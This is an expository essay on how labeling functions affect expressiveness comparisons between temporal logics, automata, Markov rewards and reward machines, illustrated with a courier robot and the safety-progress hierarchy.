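# When Labels Can Encode the Whole Requirement: What Makes Expressiveness Comparisons Between Specification Formalisms Meaningful

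## What are a trace, a label and an expressiveness claim?

A specification formalism is a language with exact rules for stating what a system ought to do. Engineers who verify programs and hardware often use temporal logics, whose formulas describe how events may follow one another. In reinforcement learning, where an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error, designers usually state the goal as a numerical reward. Some now use reward machines, small automata that change the reward as a task moves from one stage to the next. Researchers have compared these languages by asking which requirements each can express. A requirement is how someone wants a system to behave, before anyone has written it in a formalism.

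Most of these formalisms take labels as input, not the raw world. A label is a yes/no statement such as "the robot is docked". Somebody has to decide which labels there are, which complicates such comparisons.

### Environments, policies and traces

Most comparisons model the world as a Markov decision process (MDP). *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) splits an MDP into an environment and an objective. The environment is a tuple $(S, A, T, I)$: a finite set $S$ of states, a finite set $A$ of actions, a transition function $T$ that gives a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action, and a distribution $I$ over starting states. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. The objective is anything that ranks ways of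 behaving.

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) lets a policy depend on the entire history, while Subramani and colleagues admit only policies that depend on the current state, because common learning algorithms produce such policies. For example, a robot that should visit the kitchen exactly once has to remember whether it has already been there, and a policy that depends only on the current state cannot do that unless the state records the visit.

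A system consists of an environment and a policy. A trace is one infinite run of the system, $\xi = s_0 a_0 s_1 a_1 s_2 \dots$, with steps counted from 0. If the policy or the environment involves chance, one system has many possible traces.

A trace property is a set of acceptable traces. According to *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013), a system satisfies a trace property if all its traces belong to the set. Work on reinforcement learning tends to use a less strict criterion. For example, Alur and colleagues score a policy by the probability that its trace is acceptable.

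### Labels and labeling functions

A label, which logicians call an atomic proposition, is a yes/no statement with a truth value at each step of a trace. The labeling function assigns these values. Alur and colleagues use a function $L: S \to 2^{\mathcal P}$, which maps each state to the subset of the labels $\mathcal P$ that hold there. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, attach labels to transitions instead, with $L: S \times A \times S \to 2^{\mathcal P}$. In both cases the labels are memoryless, meaning they depend only on the current state or transition. Labels don't have to be memoryless, since a labeling function could also take the whole history or the future as input. The set of labeling functions that a comparison allows is its label class.

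The labeling function maps each step of a trace to a set of labels, turning the trace into a sequence of label sets. A formula over labels depends only on that sequence, so it cannot accept one trace and reject another that yields the same sequence. Designers therefore have to check that the labels keep the information the task needs. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) explicitly requires the labels to preserve enough of the history to determine the reward and when the task ends.

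### A courier robot and four requirements

Suppose a robot carries parcels through an office building. Each trace starts at the dock, where someone loads a parcel. The state consists of the robot's position and the parcel's contents, and the contents never change. The label $d$ holds at a step exactly when the robot is at the dock. Four requirements on this robot will serve as test cases.

- *Parity*: the robot is docked at every even-numbered step. At odd-numbered steps it may be docked or not.
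- *Finiteness*: the robot docks only finitely many times, so that from some step on it is never at the dock again.
- *Frequency*: the share of steps spent docked tends to one half. If $N_n$ is the number of docked steps among the first $n$, then $N_n/n \to 1/2$ as $n$ grows.
- *Secrecy*: the robot's visible route does not depend on what is in the parcel. For any two possible contents, the set of routes that an onlooker might see is the same.

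Parity, Finiteness and Frequency are trace properties, since each trace on its own either meets them or does not. Secrecy depends on comparing traces. If the robot takes the lift with books and the stairs with medicine, neither trip violates Secrecy on its own, but the difference between them leaks what the robot is carrying. A requirement on a system's whole set of traces is called a hyperproperty, and Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, lists information flow, knowledge and robustness among the concepts that require hyperproperties. Secrecy is a simple relative of noninterference, which *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) describes as the property that certain secrets stay hidden from an observer. This means that all runs whose inputs differ only in the secret must look the same from outside. If the building has no chance events and the robot takes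 exactly one route for each parcel, Secrecy requires all these routes to be the same. If there are chance events, the definition above compares only which routes are possible, and a stricter version would also compare their probabilities.

### Linear temporal logic and finite automata

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from labels using "and", "or", "not", "implies" and operators that refer to later steps. The four usual operators are below, where $p$ means "the robot holds the parcel", $o$ means "the robot is at the addressee's office" and $w$ means "the robot is in the workshop".

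| Operator | Holds at step $t$ when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| next, $\bigcirc\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at step $t+1$ | $\bigcirc d$: docked one step from now |
| always, $\Box\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at step $t$ and every later step | $\Box\neg w$: never in the workshop |
| eventually, $\Diamond\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at step $t$ or some later step | $\Diamond o$: reaches the office sooner or later |
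| until, $\varphi\,\mathcal U\,\psi$ | $\psi$ holds at step $t$ or some later step, and $\varphi$ at every step from $t$ up to that one | $p\,\mathcal U\,o$: holds the parcel until it reaches the office |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. Definitions of "until" vary between papers. *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive* (Wolper, 1983) uses a weak form, in which $\varphi\,\mathcal U\,\psi$ is also true when $\psi$ never happens, provided that $\varphi$ holds forever. Under this definition, a robot that holds its parcel forever satisfies $p\,\mathcal U\,o$.

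Much of the logic's power comes from nesting operators. $\Box\Diamond d$ holds when the robot docks infinitely often, and $\Diamond\Box\neg d$ holds when from some step on it never docks. The second formula expresses Finiteness exactly.

Parity, the requirement that the robot be docked at every even step, is harder to express. The formula $d \wedge \Box(d \to \bigcirc\neg d) \wedge \Box(\neg d \to \bigcirc d)$ starts the robot at the dock and makes it alternate. This is too strict, because it rejects a robot that never leaves the dock, which satisfies parity. Wolper proved that no other formula over $d$ alone expresses parity either. He considered sequences in which $d$ holds for the first $i$ steps, fails once and then holds forever. A formula with $n$ "next" operators has the same truth value on all such sequences with $i > n$, but parity is false when $d$ fails on an even step and true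 when it fails on an odd one.

A finite automaton has finitely many internal states and moves between them by reading one set of labels per step. The usual kind for infinite sequences is the Büchi automaton, which accepts a sequence if it can pass through one of its marked states infinitely often. Two alternating states, "even" and "odd", plus a rejecting state for an absence at an even step, are enough for Parity. A property is omega-regular if some Büchi automaton recognises it. Every LTL formula defines an omega-regular property, but no LTL formula defines Parity, which is also omega-regular. Frequency is not omega-regular over $d$, because the automaton would have to keep an unbounded count.

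### Markov rewards and reward machines

Logical formulas sort traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Rewards attach numbers to them. A Markov reward is a function $R: S \times A \times S \to \mathbb R$ that depends only on the latest transition, together with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The return of a trace is

$$G(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

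and a policy is better the higher its expected return.

Suppose the courier earns 1 for every step that it begins at the dock, with $\gamma = 0.9$. If it stays there forever, its return is 10. If it alternates between dock and corridor forever, its return is about 5.3. If it stays for the first ten steps and then leaves for good, its return is about 6.5, more than it gets by alternating. Rewards from step 100 on can change the return by less than 0.0003. Alur and colleagues also consider the limit average, which is the limit of the mean reward over the first $n$ steps as $n$ grows. Under this rule, alternating gives one half and leaving after ten steps gives zero, because the rewards from any finite number of initial steps don't affect a long-run average.

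A reward machine adds memory. Toro Icarte and colleagues define it as having a finite set $U$ of internal states, a starting state $u_0$, possibly some terminal states, a transition function $\delta_u$ that picks the next internal state from the current one and the current labels, and an output function $\delta_r$ that picks the reward function to apply. In their running example, a robot should bring coffee to an office without stepping on the decorations on the floor. The machine stays in $u_0$ until the label for coffee holds, then moves to $u_1$. From $u_1$, it ends the episode with a reward of 1 when the robot reaches the office. From either state, it ends the episode with a reward of 0 if the robot steps on a decoration. Reaching the office therefore earns a reward only after the robot has the coffee, which no Markov reward over positions can express.

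A reward machine for Parity needs only two internal states, "even" and "odd", that alternate at each step, and a penalty of 1 whenever the robot is away from the dock on an even step. The return is then zero on traces that meet Parity and negative on all others. A Markov reward is a reward machine with one internal state. Toro Icarte and colleagues also note that a reward machine can treat two histories differently only if a finite set of regular expressions over transitions distinguishes them. It cannot count how often the robot has reached a given place.

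### What a comparison claims, and what it leaves open

In the standard sense, logic A is at least as expressive as logic B if every property that can be formalised in B can also be formalised in A (Demri, Goranko and Lange, 2016, *Expressiveness*). Two formulas count as the same when exactly the same behaviours satisfy them. This test does not apply directly to rewards, which rank behaviours without dividing them into good and bad. Subramani and colleagues therefore compare rankings of policies. An LTL formula ranks policies by their probability of satisfying it, and a reward function ranks them by expected return. They count formalism X as at least as expressive as Y if, in every environment, X can produce every ranking that Y can.

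Other authors set weaker or stronger requirements. Alur and colleagues require only that the best policies under the translated objective also be best under the original, but the same translation must work for all transition probabilities. Subramani and colleagues allow the matching objective to change from one environment to the next. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that this makes a difference, because some tasks have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single reward function that works in all of them.

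These definitions do at least spell out their terms. A further parameter usually stays in the background, namely whether the author fixes the labels before naming the requirement or picks them afterwards. Write $\mathrm{Exp}(F, L)$ for the set of requirements that formalism $F$ can express when the labeling function $L$ supplies the labels, and let $C$ be the label class. If the labels come first, "A is at least as expressive as B" means

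$$\mathrm{Exp}(B, L) \subseteq \mathrm{Exp}(A, L) \quad \text{for every } L \in C.$$

If the labels come afterwards, each requirement may have labels made to measure, and the claim becomes

$$\bigcup_{L \in C} \mathrm{Exp}(B, L) \subseteq \bigcup_{L \in C} \mathrm{Exp}(A, L).$$

The two can differ, as they do for Parity. With $d$ as the only label, automata express Parity and LTL does not. If we add a label $q$ that holds at exactly the even-numbered steps, Parity becomes $\Box(q \to d)$, a simple LTL formula. The logic is unchanged, but the labeling function now tracks whether each step is even. Whether that is allowed depends on the class $C$. The label $q$ is not memoryless unless the designer has put a clock into the state, because the robot may otherwise be in the same state at steps 4 and 5.

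Wolper himself points to this way out. He writes Parity with a quantifier over labels:

$$\exists q\,\big(q \wedge \Box(q \to \bigcirc\neg q) \wedge \Box(\neg q \to \bigcirc q) \wedge \Box(q \to d)\big).$$

The first three conditions force $q$ to alternate from step 0, and the last one ties the dock to $q$. *QLTL Model-Checking* explains that such a formula is true when some labeling of the execution with the new proposition makes the rest of the formula true. The labeling is chosen after the trace is fixed. LTL with this quantifier is known as QPTL, and it expresses all omega-regular properties, as *The Complexity of HyperQPTL* (2024) notes. The extra power comes from using labels as memory. To turn an automaton into a formula, Finkbeiner and Schewe (2008), in *Automata, Games and Verification*, introduce one new label for each state, so that the labels record the automaton's state at each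 step.

Published comparisons handle labels in different ways. Subramani and colleagues fix LTL's labels in advance as the transitions of the environment, while Alur and colleagues treat the labeling function as given along with the simulator. The choice of states can matter in the same way as the choice of labels. Abel and colleagues give "always move in the same direction" as a task that no Markov reward captures in a grid world, "with state defined as an (x,y) pair". If the state also included the direction of the last move, a reward for repeating that move would favour exactly the walks that never change direction. In practice, labels are not always fixed first. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) considers the case in which both the reward machine and the labeling function are unknown.

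If labels can be chosen after the requirement is known and the class $C$ is unrestricted, a single label could mean "the requirement is met", and LTL, automata and reward machines would all be equally expressive. If labels are memoryless and fixed in advance, the formalisms differ clearly, but some differences may be due more to a poor set of labels than to any weakness of the formalism. Intermediate restrictions could require that a label depend only on the past, be computable, be computable by a finite automaton, use only what an observer can see, or take a single trace as its input. Which of these restrictions keep a comparison from being trivial, and which differences between the formalisms remain under them?

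## Why does an unrestricted label make every requirement expressible?

If nothing restricts the labels, one label is enough to express any requirement. An unrestricted labeling function can take the whole trace as input, including everything that happens after the step it is labeling. Let $L(\xi, t)$ be the set of labels that hold at step $t$ of trace $\xi$. For any trace property $R$, however complicated, define a label $r$ by

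$$r \in L(\xi, t) \iff t = 0 \text{ and } \xi \in R.$$

LTL evaluates a formula at step 0, so the formula $r$, which has no operators, is true on exactly the traces in $R$.

Automata and reward machines can use the same label. An automaton accepts or rejects as soon as it reads the first set of labels. A reward machine with one internal state gives a reward of 1 whenever $r$ holds, so the return is 1 on traces in $R$ and 0 on all others. A policy's expected return is then the probability that its trace lies in $R$, which is also the quantity used to rank policies under LTL.

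### Frequency as a single letter

Neither LTL nor Büchi automata can express Frequency, the requirement that the share of docked steps tend to one half, when $d$ is the only label. Now let a label $f$ hold at step 0 exactly when $N_n/n \to 1/2$. Suppose two robots both alternate between dock and corridor for a million steps, after which the first keeps alternating and the second stays docked forever. Only the first robot meets Frequency, because the second's share of docked steps tends to 1. So $f$ is true at step 0 of the first trace and false at step 0 of the second, a million steps before the robots' behavior differs. The formula $f$ gives the right answer for both, but the count, the ratio and the limit are all in the definition of the label.

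This argument does not depend on LTL. Suppose a formalism has a specification $\varphi$ that accepts some label sequence $w^+$ and rejects another, $w^-$. A labeling function that maps every trace in $R$ to $w^+$ and every other trace to $w^-$ makes $\varphi$ express $R$. The same $\varphi$ works for every requirement, and only the labeling function changes. A formalism whose only formula is $\Box p$ is then as expressive as LTL, since the labeling function can make $p$ true at every step of traces in $R$ and false at every step of all others. The argument fails only for formalisms in which every specification accepts all label sequences or none.

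Verdicts on whole traces also occur in practice. In *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026), the reward is a function of the whole trajectory over a fixed number of steps, and it can be just a yes/no signal of whether the trajectory satisfies the specification. One example is the language $a^n b^n$, a run of $a$'s followed by an equally long run of $b$'s. No finite automaton recognises this language, but if the signal counted as a label, an automaton could accept the right trajectories by checking that label.

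Labels can also encode a numerical score. Suppose each trace has a score $g(\xi)$ between 0 and 2. Write the score in binary as $g(\xi) = \sum_t b_t(\xi)\,2^{-t}$ and let a label $b$ hold at step $t$ exactly when $b_t(\xi) = 1$. With $\gamma = 1/2$, a reward of 1 whenever $b$ holds gives a return of exactly $g(\xi)$. (One theorem of Subramani and colleagues gets similar expressive power by applying an arbitrary function to the return.) An LTL formula cannot express such a score because it is only true or false on each trace. As Subramani and colleagues point out, LTL cannot put three deterministic policies in strict order in a deterministic environment, because each policy produces one trace, which the formula values at 0 or 1. This holds for any choice of labels, so unrestricted labels let LTL express every yes/no requirement on traces, but not every ranking.

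### A label that also takes the system as input

Secrecy depends on a whole set of traces, so a label that takes only one trace as input cannot report whether a robot meets it. The courier that takes the lift with books and the stairs with medicine shares a trace, the one in which books go up in the lift, with a courier that always takes the lift. The first violates Secrecy and the second meets it, so the label would have to be both false and true on that trace. The labeling function therefore needs the system $M$ as a further input. For any requirement $H$ on systems, let

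$$h \in L(\xi, t, M) \iff t = 0 \text{ and } M \text{ satisfies } H.$$

If $M$ satisfies $H$, the label $h$ is true at the start of every trace of $M$. Otherwise, it is false at the start of every trace. So $M$ satisfies the formula $h$ exactly when it satisfies $H$. If $H$ is Secrecy, this lets a logic that evaluates one trace at a time express a hyperproperty.

System-dependent labels can also express requirements on policies. Abel and colleagues study a task with two states and two actions, where the acceptable policies are the two that use each action in exactly one state. No Markov reward makes only these two optimal, because if both are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, and the policies that use the same action in both states are optimal too. But if a label holds at step 0 exactly when the policy is acceptable, a reward of 1 for that label gives the acceptable policies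 a return of 1 and the others 0.

In another of their examples, the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that the agent never reaches. The two policies produce the same traces, so nothing that depends only on traces can separate them, but a label that takes the policy as input can. It is doubtful whether this difference is a requirement, since a requirement concerns how a system behaves and the two policies behave identically.

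### Expressiveness relative to a label class

These constructions succeed because the labeling function can be anything, so a claim about expressiveness has to include the label class. A requirement $R$ is expressible in formalism $F$ relative to a label class $C$ if there are a labeling function $L \in C$ and a specification $\varphi$ in $F$ such that, for every trace $\xi$,

$$L(\xi) \models \varphi \iff \xi \in R,$$

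where $L(\xi)$ is the sequence of label sets that $L$ assigns to $\xi$. For labels that depend on the system, the condition instead compares whether $M$ satisfies $\varphi$ with whether $M$ satisfies $R$, for every system $M$. Write $\mathrm{Exp}_C(F)$ for the set of all requirements expressible in this sense. It is the union of the sets $\mathrm{Exp}(F, L)$ over all $L$ in $C$.

Enlarging the label class never makes a formalism less expressive. If $C \subseteq C'$, then $\mathrm{Exp}_C(F) \subseteq \mathrm{Exp}_{C'}(F)$, because any labeling function and specification that express a requirement $R$ under $C$ are still available under $C'$. But the difference in expressiveness between two formalisms can grow or shrink. The table compares LTL and Büchi automata under four label classes, each containing the one above it.

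| Label class | LTL | Büchi automata | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| one label that always holds | only requirements that all traces meet or none do | the same | equal |
| the same label and $d$ | not Parity | Parity, not Frequency | automata express more |
| all finite-state labels | Parity, not Frequency | Parity, not Frequency | equal |
| all labels | everything | everything | equal |

The last two rows show different failures. When all labels are allowed, both formalisms are universal, meaning that they express every trace property. When only finite-state labels are allowed, both express exactly the omega-regular properties of the trace. They are then equally expressive although neither is universal, and this is what "collapse" will mean from here on. Finite-state labels don't make automata more expressive, because an automaton could compute the labels itself. They make LTL much more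 expressive, because the labels can track the state of a deterministic automaton, and a formula built from $\Box\Diamond$ can then specify which of those states must recur. This lets LTL express every omega-regular property, because deterministic automata with a somewhat richer acceptance condition than Büchi's recognise all of them.

Some formalisms remain universal even when labels are restricted. Suppose each state of the courier's world has its own label and there are no other labels. LTL then fails to express Parity and automata fail to express Frequency, so the familiar differences return. But Alur and colleagues allow a specification to be any set of label sequences. Because the label sequence now determines the state sequence, every requirement on the state sequence matches some such set, and their formalism remains universal. The policy orderings that Subramani and colleagues include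 in their comparison are universal for a similar reason. The specification there is the ranking itself, so no choice of labels could make it less expressive.

### Memoryless labels and enlarged states

The construction fails for memoryless labels when the state space is fixed. Every trace of the courier starts at the dock, so at step 0 a label on states can depend only on what is in the parcel, not on whether the robot will meet Parity or Frequency.

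A finite state space also makes it matter less who chooses the labels and when. If each state has its own label, any other memoryless label is equivalent to "the robot is in one of these states", a disjunction that LTL and automata can already express. LTL can therefore express the same requirements with this one labeling function as with all memoryless labels, and choosing the labels after seeing the requirement brings no advantage. The transitions that Subramani and colleagues use as LTL's labels work in the same way. Memoryless labels are still the usual choice in reinforcement learning. The benchmark paper *SpecRLBench* (2026) reports that such work typically assumes a labeling function on states.

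All of this depends on a fixed state space, and states are a modelling choice. Suppose a designer adds two bits to the courier's state. One records whether the current step is even, and the other, $m$, switches on permanently when the robot first misses the dock at an even step. Both bits depend only on the past, and the enlarged environment is still an MDP. The label $m$ is memoryless on the new states, and $\Box\neg m$ expresses Parity. A Markov reward can now express Parity too, by giving a penalty whenever $m$ holds.

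Adding a record of history to the state is a well-established technique. *Rewarding Behaviors*, by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, starts from rewards that depend on history, such as a reward for delivering coffee only if someone has asked for it. The paper writes these rewards as formulas about the past and gives an algorithm that attaches to each state a formula recording the relevant history. Each expanded state is a base state with "a label that summarizes relevant history". For every possible trajectory, the reward for the history in the original model equals the reward for the last expanded state in the new one, so a Markov reward on the expanded states can express the original history-dependent reward.

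Reward machines use the same idea. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that a reward machine's rewards may depend on history when defined over the environment's states $S$, but are Markov over $S \times U$, where $U$ is the set of the machine's internal states. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) applies this to an agent that sees only observations. If the machine tracks everything relevant, adding its state to the observation makes the environment Markovian again.

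In the extreme case, the state could be the entire history. *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (2009) treats the state as a function of the history, $s_t = \Phi(h_t)$, and looks for a good $\Phi$. If $\Phi$ keeps everything, a memoryless label on the new states is the same as a past-only label on the old ones. A comparison that requires memoryless labels therefore still allows every past-only label if the designer is free to choose the states. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) makes labels depend on history more directly, by letting the labeling function take a whole sequence of experiences as input instead of a single transition.

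An enlarged state can hold a verdict that the past has already settled, as $m$ does, but whether the robot meets Frequency depends on what it does later. If the state at step 0 already contained that verdict, the probabilities of the starting states would depend on the robot's policy, and the model would no longer be an MDP. Alur and colleagues let a designer replace an MDP with a larger one, but require that the new states, and the rule that maps them back to the old ones, not depend on the environment's transition probabilities. This rules out labels whose values depend on the dynamics, although the states may still record as much history as a finite set allows.

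### Is a free label harmless if somebody still has to define it?

One could object that this doesn't matter because no working engineer will ever rely on a one-letter formula for Frequency. Somebody has to write the program or install the sensor that decides when the label holds. According to *Do It for HER* (2026), users of reward machines and of many logics must implement the mapping from states to labels separately. Bacchus and colleagues note that designing enlarged states by hand takes considerable cleverness, which is why they automated it. An engineer who tried to build $f$ would face the whole difficulty of Frequency again, and LTL would not help.

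This is largely right about practice, but it does not make the comparison meaningful. If somebody must be able to define the labels, then the label class is restricted to labels that people can define and some device can evaluate, and what LTL and automata can express depends on exactly which labels those are. Automata express more than LTL when $d$ is the only label, but the two are equally expressive when all finite-state labels are allowed. The reply therefore implies that a comparison has to name its label class.

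An unrestricted label puts part of the specification outside the formalism. If a label $q$ marks the even steps, "LTL can express Parity" is partly a claim about the language in which a programmer wrote the routine that computes $q$. Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, who receives only a signal from her. They separate the question of what the task is from the question of which signal can convey it. If a label means "this trace meets the requirement", the signal restates the task, so asking which signal can convey it is trivial.

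Labels need not be simple. Even "the robot is docked" may depend on a camera and a trained classifier, and every specification language takes some statements as given. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), for example, a reward machine gets its meaning from a labeling function, which can be any function on states, so the same machine can reward quite different behaviour under different labels. The difficulty of defining a label is therefore a poor test of whether a comparison should allow it. The labels $d$ and $f$ differ much more clearly in their inputs. A sensor at the dock can evaluate $d$ from the current state alone, whereas the value of $f$ at step 0 depends on steps the robot has not yet taken.

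## What can be expressed if a label may look only at the past?

The simplest way to exclude labels such as $f$ is to let a label depend on what has happened so far and on nothing later. Write $\xi_{\le t}$ for the prefix $s_0 a_0 s_1 \dots s_t$ of a trace $\xi$. A labeling function $L$ is past-only if there is a function $\lambda$ on finite prefixes such that

$$L(\xi, t) = \lambda(\xi_{\le t}) \quad \text{for every trace } \xi \text{ and every step } t.$$

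If a label depends only on the past, two traces that agree up to step $t$ have the same labels up to step $t$. The only other restriction on $\lambda$ is that its set of possible values is finite. It may require unlimited memory, and it need not be computable. For example, "the robot has missed the dock at some even step" and "the robot has spent more than half of its time so far at the dock" are both past-only labels.

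A counting argument shows that labels that look only at the past cannot express every requirement. With finitely many states and actions, there are only countably many finite prefixes, so there are no more past-only labeling functions than real numbers. Since there are only countably many formulas and automata, LTL and automata with these labels express at most as many requirements as there are real numbers, and there are strictly more sets of traces than that. But the argument does not identify a specific inexpressible requirement, and the inexpressible ones might all be requirements that nobody would ever write down.

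### Always, eventually, infinitely often

A past-only label $p$ amounts to the set of finite prefixes at whose last step $p$ holds. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) starts from such a set and builds four sets of infinite traces: those with all their prefixes in the set, those with at least one, those with infinitely many, and those with all but finitely many. These are the traces that satisfy $\Box p$, $\Diamond p$, $\Box\Diamond p$ and $\Diamond\Box p$, respectively.

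Manna and Pnueli then match the four patterns with kinds of sets from topology. The distance between two different traces is $2^{-j}$, where $j$ is the first step at which they differ, so traces that agree for longer are closer. A set of traces is open if each trace in it has a finite prefix that guarantees membership, whatever follows. "The robot docks at least ten times" is open, because a prefix with ten dockings guarantees it. A set is closed if its complement is open, so each trace outside a closed set has a finite prefix that rules out membership. Parity is closed, because one absence at an even step rules it out.

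Formulas of the form $\Box p$ express exactly the closed sets. If a trace violates $\Box p$, then $p$ fails at some step $t$, and it fails there on every trace with the same prefix up to $t$. The violating traces therefore form an open set. Conversely, for any closed set $R$, let $p$ hold at step $t$ exactly when the prefix up to $t$ has a continuation in $R$. Then $p$ holds at every step of a trace in $R$. Since $R$ is closed, any trace outside $R$ has a prefix with no continuation in $R$, and $p$ fails at the end of that prefix. For Parity, $p$ holds until the robot first misses the dock at an even step.

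Formulas of the form $\Diamond p$ express exactly the open sets, because $\Diamond p$ is the negation of $\Box\neg p$.

The pattern $\Box\Diamond p$ expresses exactly the countable intersections of open sets. In one direction, the traces on which $p$ holds at least $k$ times form an open set for each $k$, and $p$ holds infinitely often on the traces in all of these sets. For the other direction, let $R$ be the intersection of open sets $O_1, O_2, \dots$, and say that a prefix secures $O_k$ if all its continuations belong to $O_k$. Let $n(u)$ be the largest $n$, at most the length of the prefix $u$, such that $u$ secures all of $O_1, \dots, O_n$. Along a trace, $n(u)$ starts at 0 and never decreases. Let $p$ hold at exactly the steps where $n(u)$ increases. If the trace is in $R$, then for each $k$ some prefix of it secures $O_k$, so $n(u)$ grows without bound and $p$ holds infinitely often.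 If the trace is not in $R$, then none of its prefixes secures some $O_k$, so $n(u)$ stays below $k$ and $p$ holds fewer than $k$ times.

The same construction expresses some requirements that seem to need more than one label. Suppose the share of docked steps must come arbitrarily close to one half infinitely often, though it may stray in between. A counter $k$ starts at 1. Whenever the share so far is within $1/k$ of one half, $p$ holds at that step and $k$ increases by one. Then $\Box\Diamond p$ is true on exactly the traces that meet the requirement.

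Finally, $\Diamond\Box p$ gives the complements of these sets, which are the countable unions of closed sets. The table lists the names Manna and Pnueli use for the classes, including the two they build from the basic four. *The Safety-Progress Classification* (Chang, Manna and Pnueli, 1993) presents the hierarchy under that name.

| Class | Formula over past-only labels | Sets of traces | Example |
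|---|---|---|---|
| safety | $\Box p$ | closed | Parity |
| guarantee | $\Diamond p$ | open | the robot docks at least ten times |
| obligation | Boolean combinations of $\Box p$ and $\Diamond p$ | Boolean combinations of open sets | if the robot ever enters the workshop, it docks at some later step |
| recurrence | $\Box\Diamond p$ | countable intersections of open sets | the robot docks infinitely often |
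| persistence | $\Diamond\Box p$ | countable unions of closed sets | Finiteness |
| reactivity | Boolean combinations of $\Box\Diamond p$ and $\Diamond\Box p$ | Boolean combinations of the two classes above | if the robot docks infinitely often, it also enters the workshop infinitely often |

Most specifications that engineers write belong to the lower classes. The documentation of Spot, a tool for LTL and automata, sorts 55 common LTL patterns that Dwyer and colleagues collected in 1998 by the most precise class that contains each one. Of these, 37 are safety patterns, 12 are recurrence patterns, and the remaining six are spread across the other four classes.

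### What past-only labels cannot do for a single pattern

Past-only labels cannot turn a persistence requirement into a recurrence formula. Suppose that $\Box\Diamond p$ expressed Finiteness for some past-only label $p$, and that the robot can move freely between the dock and the corridor. The robot leaves the dock and stays away until $p$ holds. $p$ must eventually hold, because a robot that stayed away forever would meet Finiteness, so $p$ would hold infinitely often. As soon as $p$ holds, the robot docks once, leaves and waits for $p$ to hold again. If it repeats this forever, $p$ holds infinitely often but so does docking, so the formula accepts a trace that violates Finiteness.

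Deterministic and nondeterministic Büchi automata therefore still differ in what they can express when labels may look only at the past. The state of a deterministic Büchi automaton depends only on the past, so "the automaton is in a marked state" is a past-only label, and such automata express exactly the recurrence class. They cannot express Finiteness under any past-only labeling. A nondeterministic Büchi automaton can express it by guessing when the robot has docked for the last time and rejecting if it docks again.

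Manna and Pnueli remark that the obligation class is the intersection of the recurrence and persistence classes. This is right for omega-regular properties, but it fails when labels have unlimited memory. For arbitrary sets of traces, the intersection is much larger than the class of Boolean combinations of open sets, as Selivanov (2021) points out in *Wadge Degrees of Classes of ω-Regular k-Partitions*. For example, suppose the robot waits at the dock for $n$ steps before it first leaves, and must then return an even number of times, at most $n$. Let $p$ hold at a step if the number of returns so far is even and at most $n$. On every trace, $p$ eventually stops changing, so $\Box\Diamond p$ and $\Diamond\Box p$ both express the requirement. But $p$ can change $n$ times before it settles, and $n$ has no upper limit, whereas an obligation formula with a fixed number of parts can only follow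 a fixed number of changes.

### LTL and automata become equally expressive

Over labels fixed in advance, automata can express more than LTL. *The Expressive Power of Linear-time Temporal Logic* (Kumar, 2010) reviews the classical results for finite words. LTL has the same power as first-order logic over words, in which variables stand for positions. This logic defines exactly the star-free languages, which regular expressions can describe with complement but without the repetition operator, and which aperiodic automata recognise. Selivanov defines an automaton as aperiodic if, whenever repeating an input sequence returns it to the state it started from, reading the sequence once does too. The two-state clock for Parity is not aperiodic, because one step takes it from "even" to "odd" and a second step takes it back.

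Past-only labels close this gap as finite-state labels do, by tracking the state of a deterministic automaton. Finkel (2008), in *Topological Complexity of Context-Free ω-Languages*, recalls McNaughton's theorem, which provides such an automaton for every omega-regular condition on label sequences. If a past-only label $r_q$ marks the steps at which the automaton is in state $q$, the condition is a Boolean combination of the formulas $\Box\Diamond r_q$. So whatever an automaton or an LTL formula expresses over past-only labels is a Boolean combination of countable intersections of open sets. Conversely, each such intersection has a formula $\Box\Diamond p$, and LTL can combine these with "and", "or" and "not". Hence

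$$\mathrm{Exp}_{\text{past}}(\text{LTL}) = \mathrm{Exp}_{\text{past}}(\text{Büchi automata}) = \text{the reactivity class.}$$

Only "infinitely often" and the Boolean connectives are needed from LTL here, because the labels encode the rest of the requirement. Manna and Pnueli state a related normal form for LTL itself, in which every formula is equivalent to a finite conjunction of formulas $\Box\Diamond p_i \vee \Diamond\Box q_i$, where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are formulas about the past. They also note that each additional conjunct adds expressive power, so no fixed number of conjuncts is enough for every requirement.

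Past-only labels make the formalisms equally expressive, as finite-state labels do, but the class of requirements they can all express is much larger. For example, "the robot makes exactly as many deliveries before its first docking after noon as after that docking" is not omega-regular, but a past-only label can track both counts, and an LTL formula can then use that label.

### Why the limit lies where it does

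If two traces agree up to step $t$, a past-only labeling gives them label sequences that also agree up to step $t$. The labeling is therefore a continuous map from traces to label sequences, meaning that each finite piece of the output depends only on a finite piece of the input.

Let $V$ be a set of label sequences, for instance those that satisfy a given formula, and let $L^{-1}(V)$ be the set of traces whose label sequences are in $V$. If $V$ is open, then $L^{-1}(V)$ is open, because some finite prefix of the label sequence guarantees membership in $V$, and that prefix depends only on a finite prefix of the trace. The operation $L^{-1}$ also commutes with complements, countable unions and countable intersections. For example, a trace is in $L^{-1}$ of an intersection exactly if it is in $L^{-1}$ of every member. So if $V$ is built from open sets by these operations, $L^{-1}(V)$ is built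 from open sets by the same operations in the same order.

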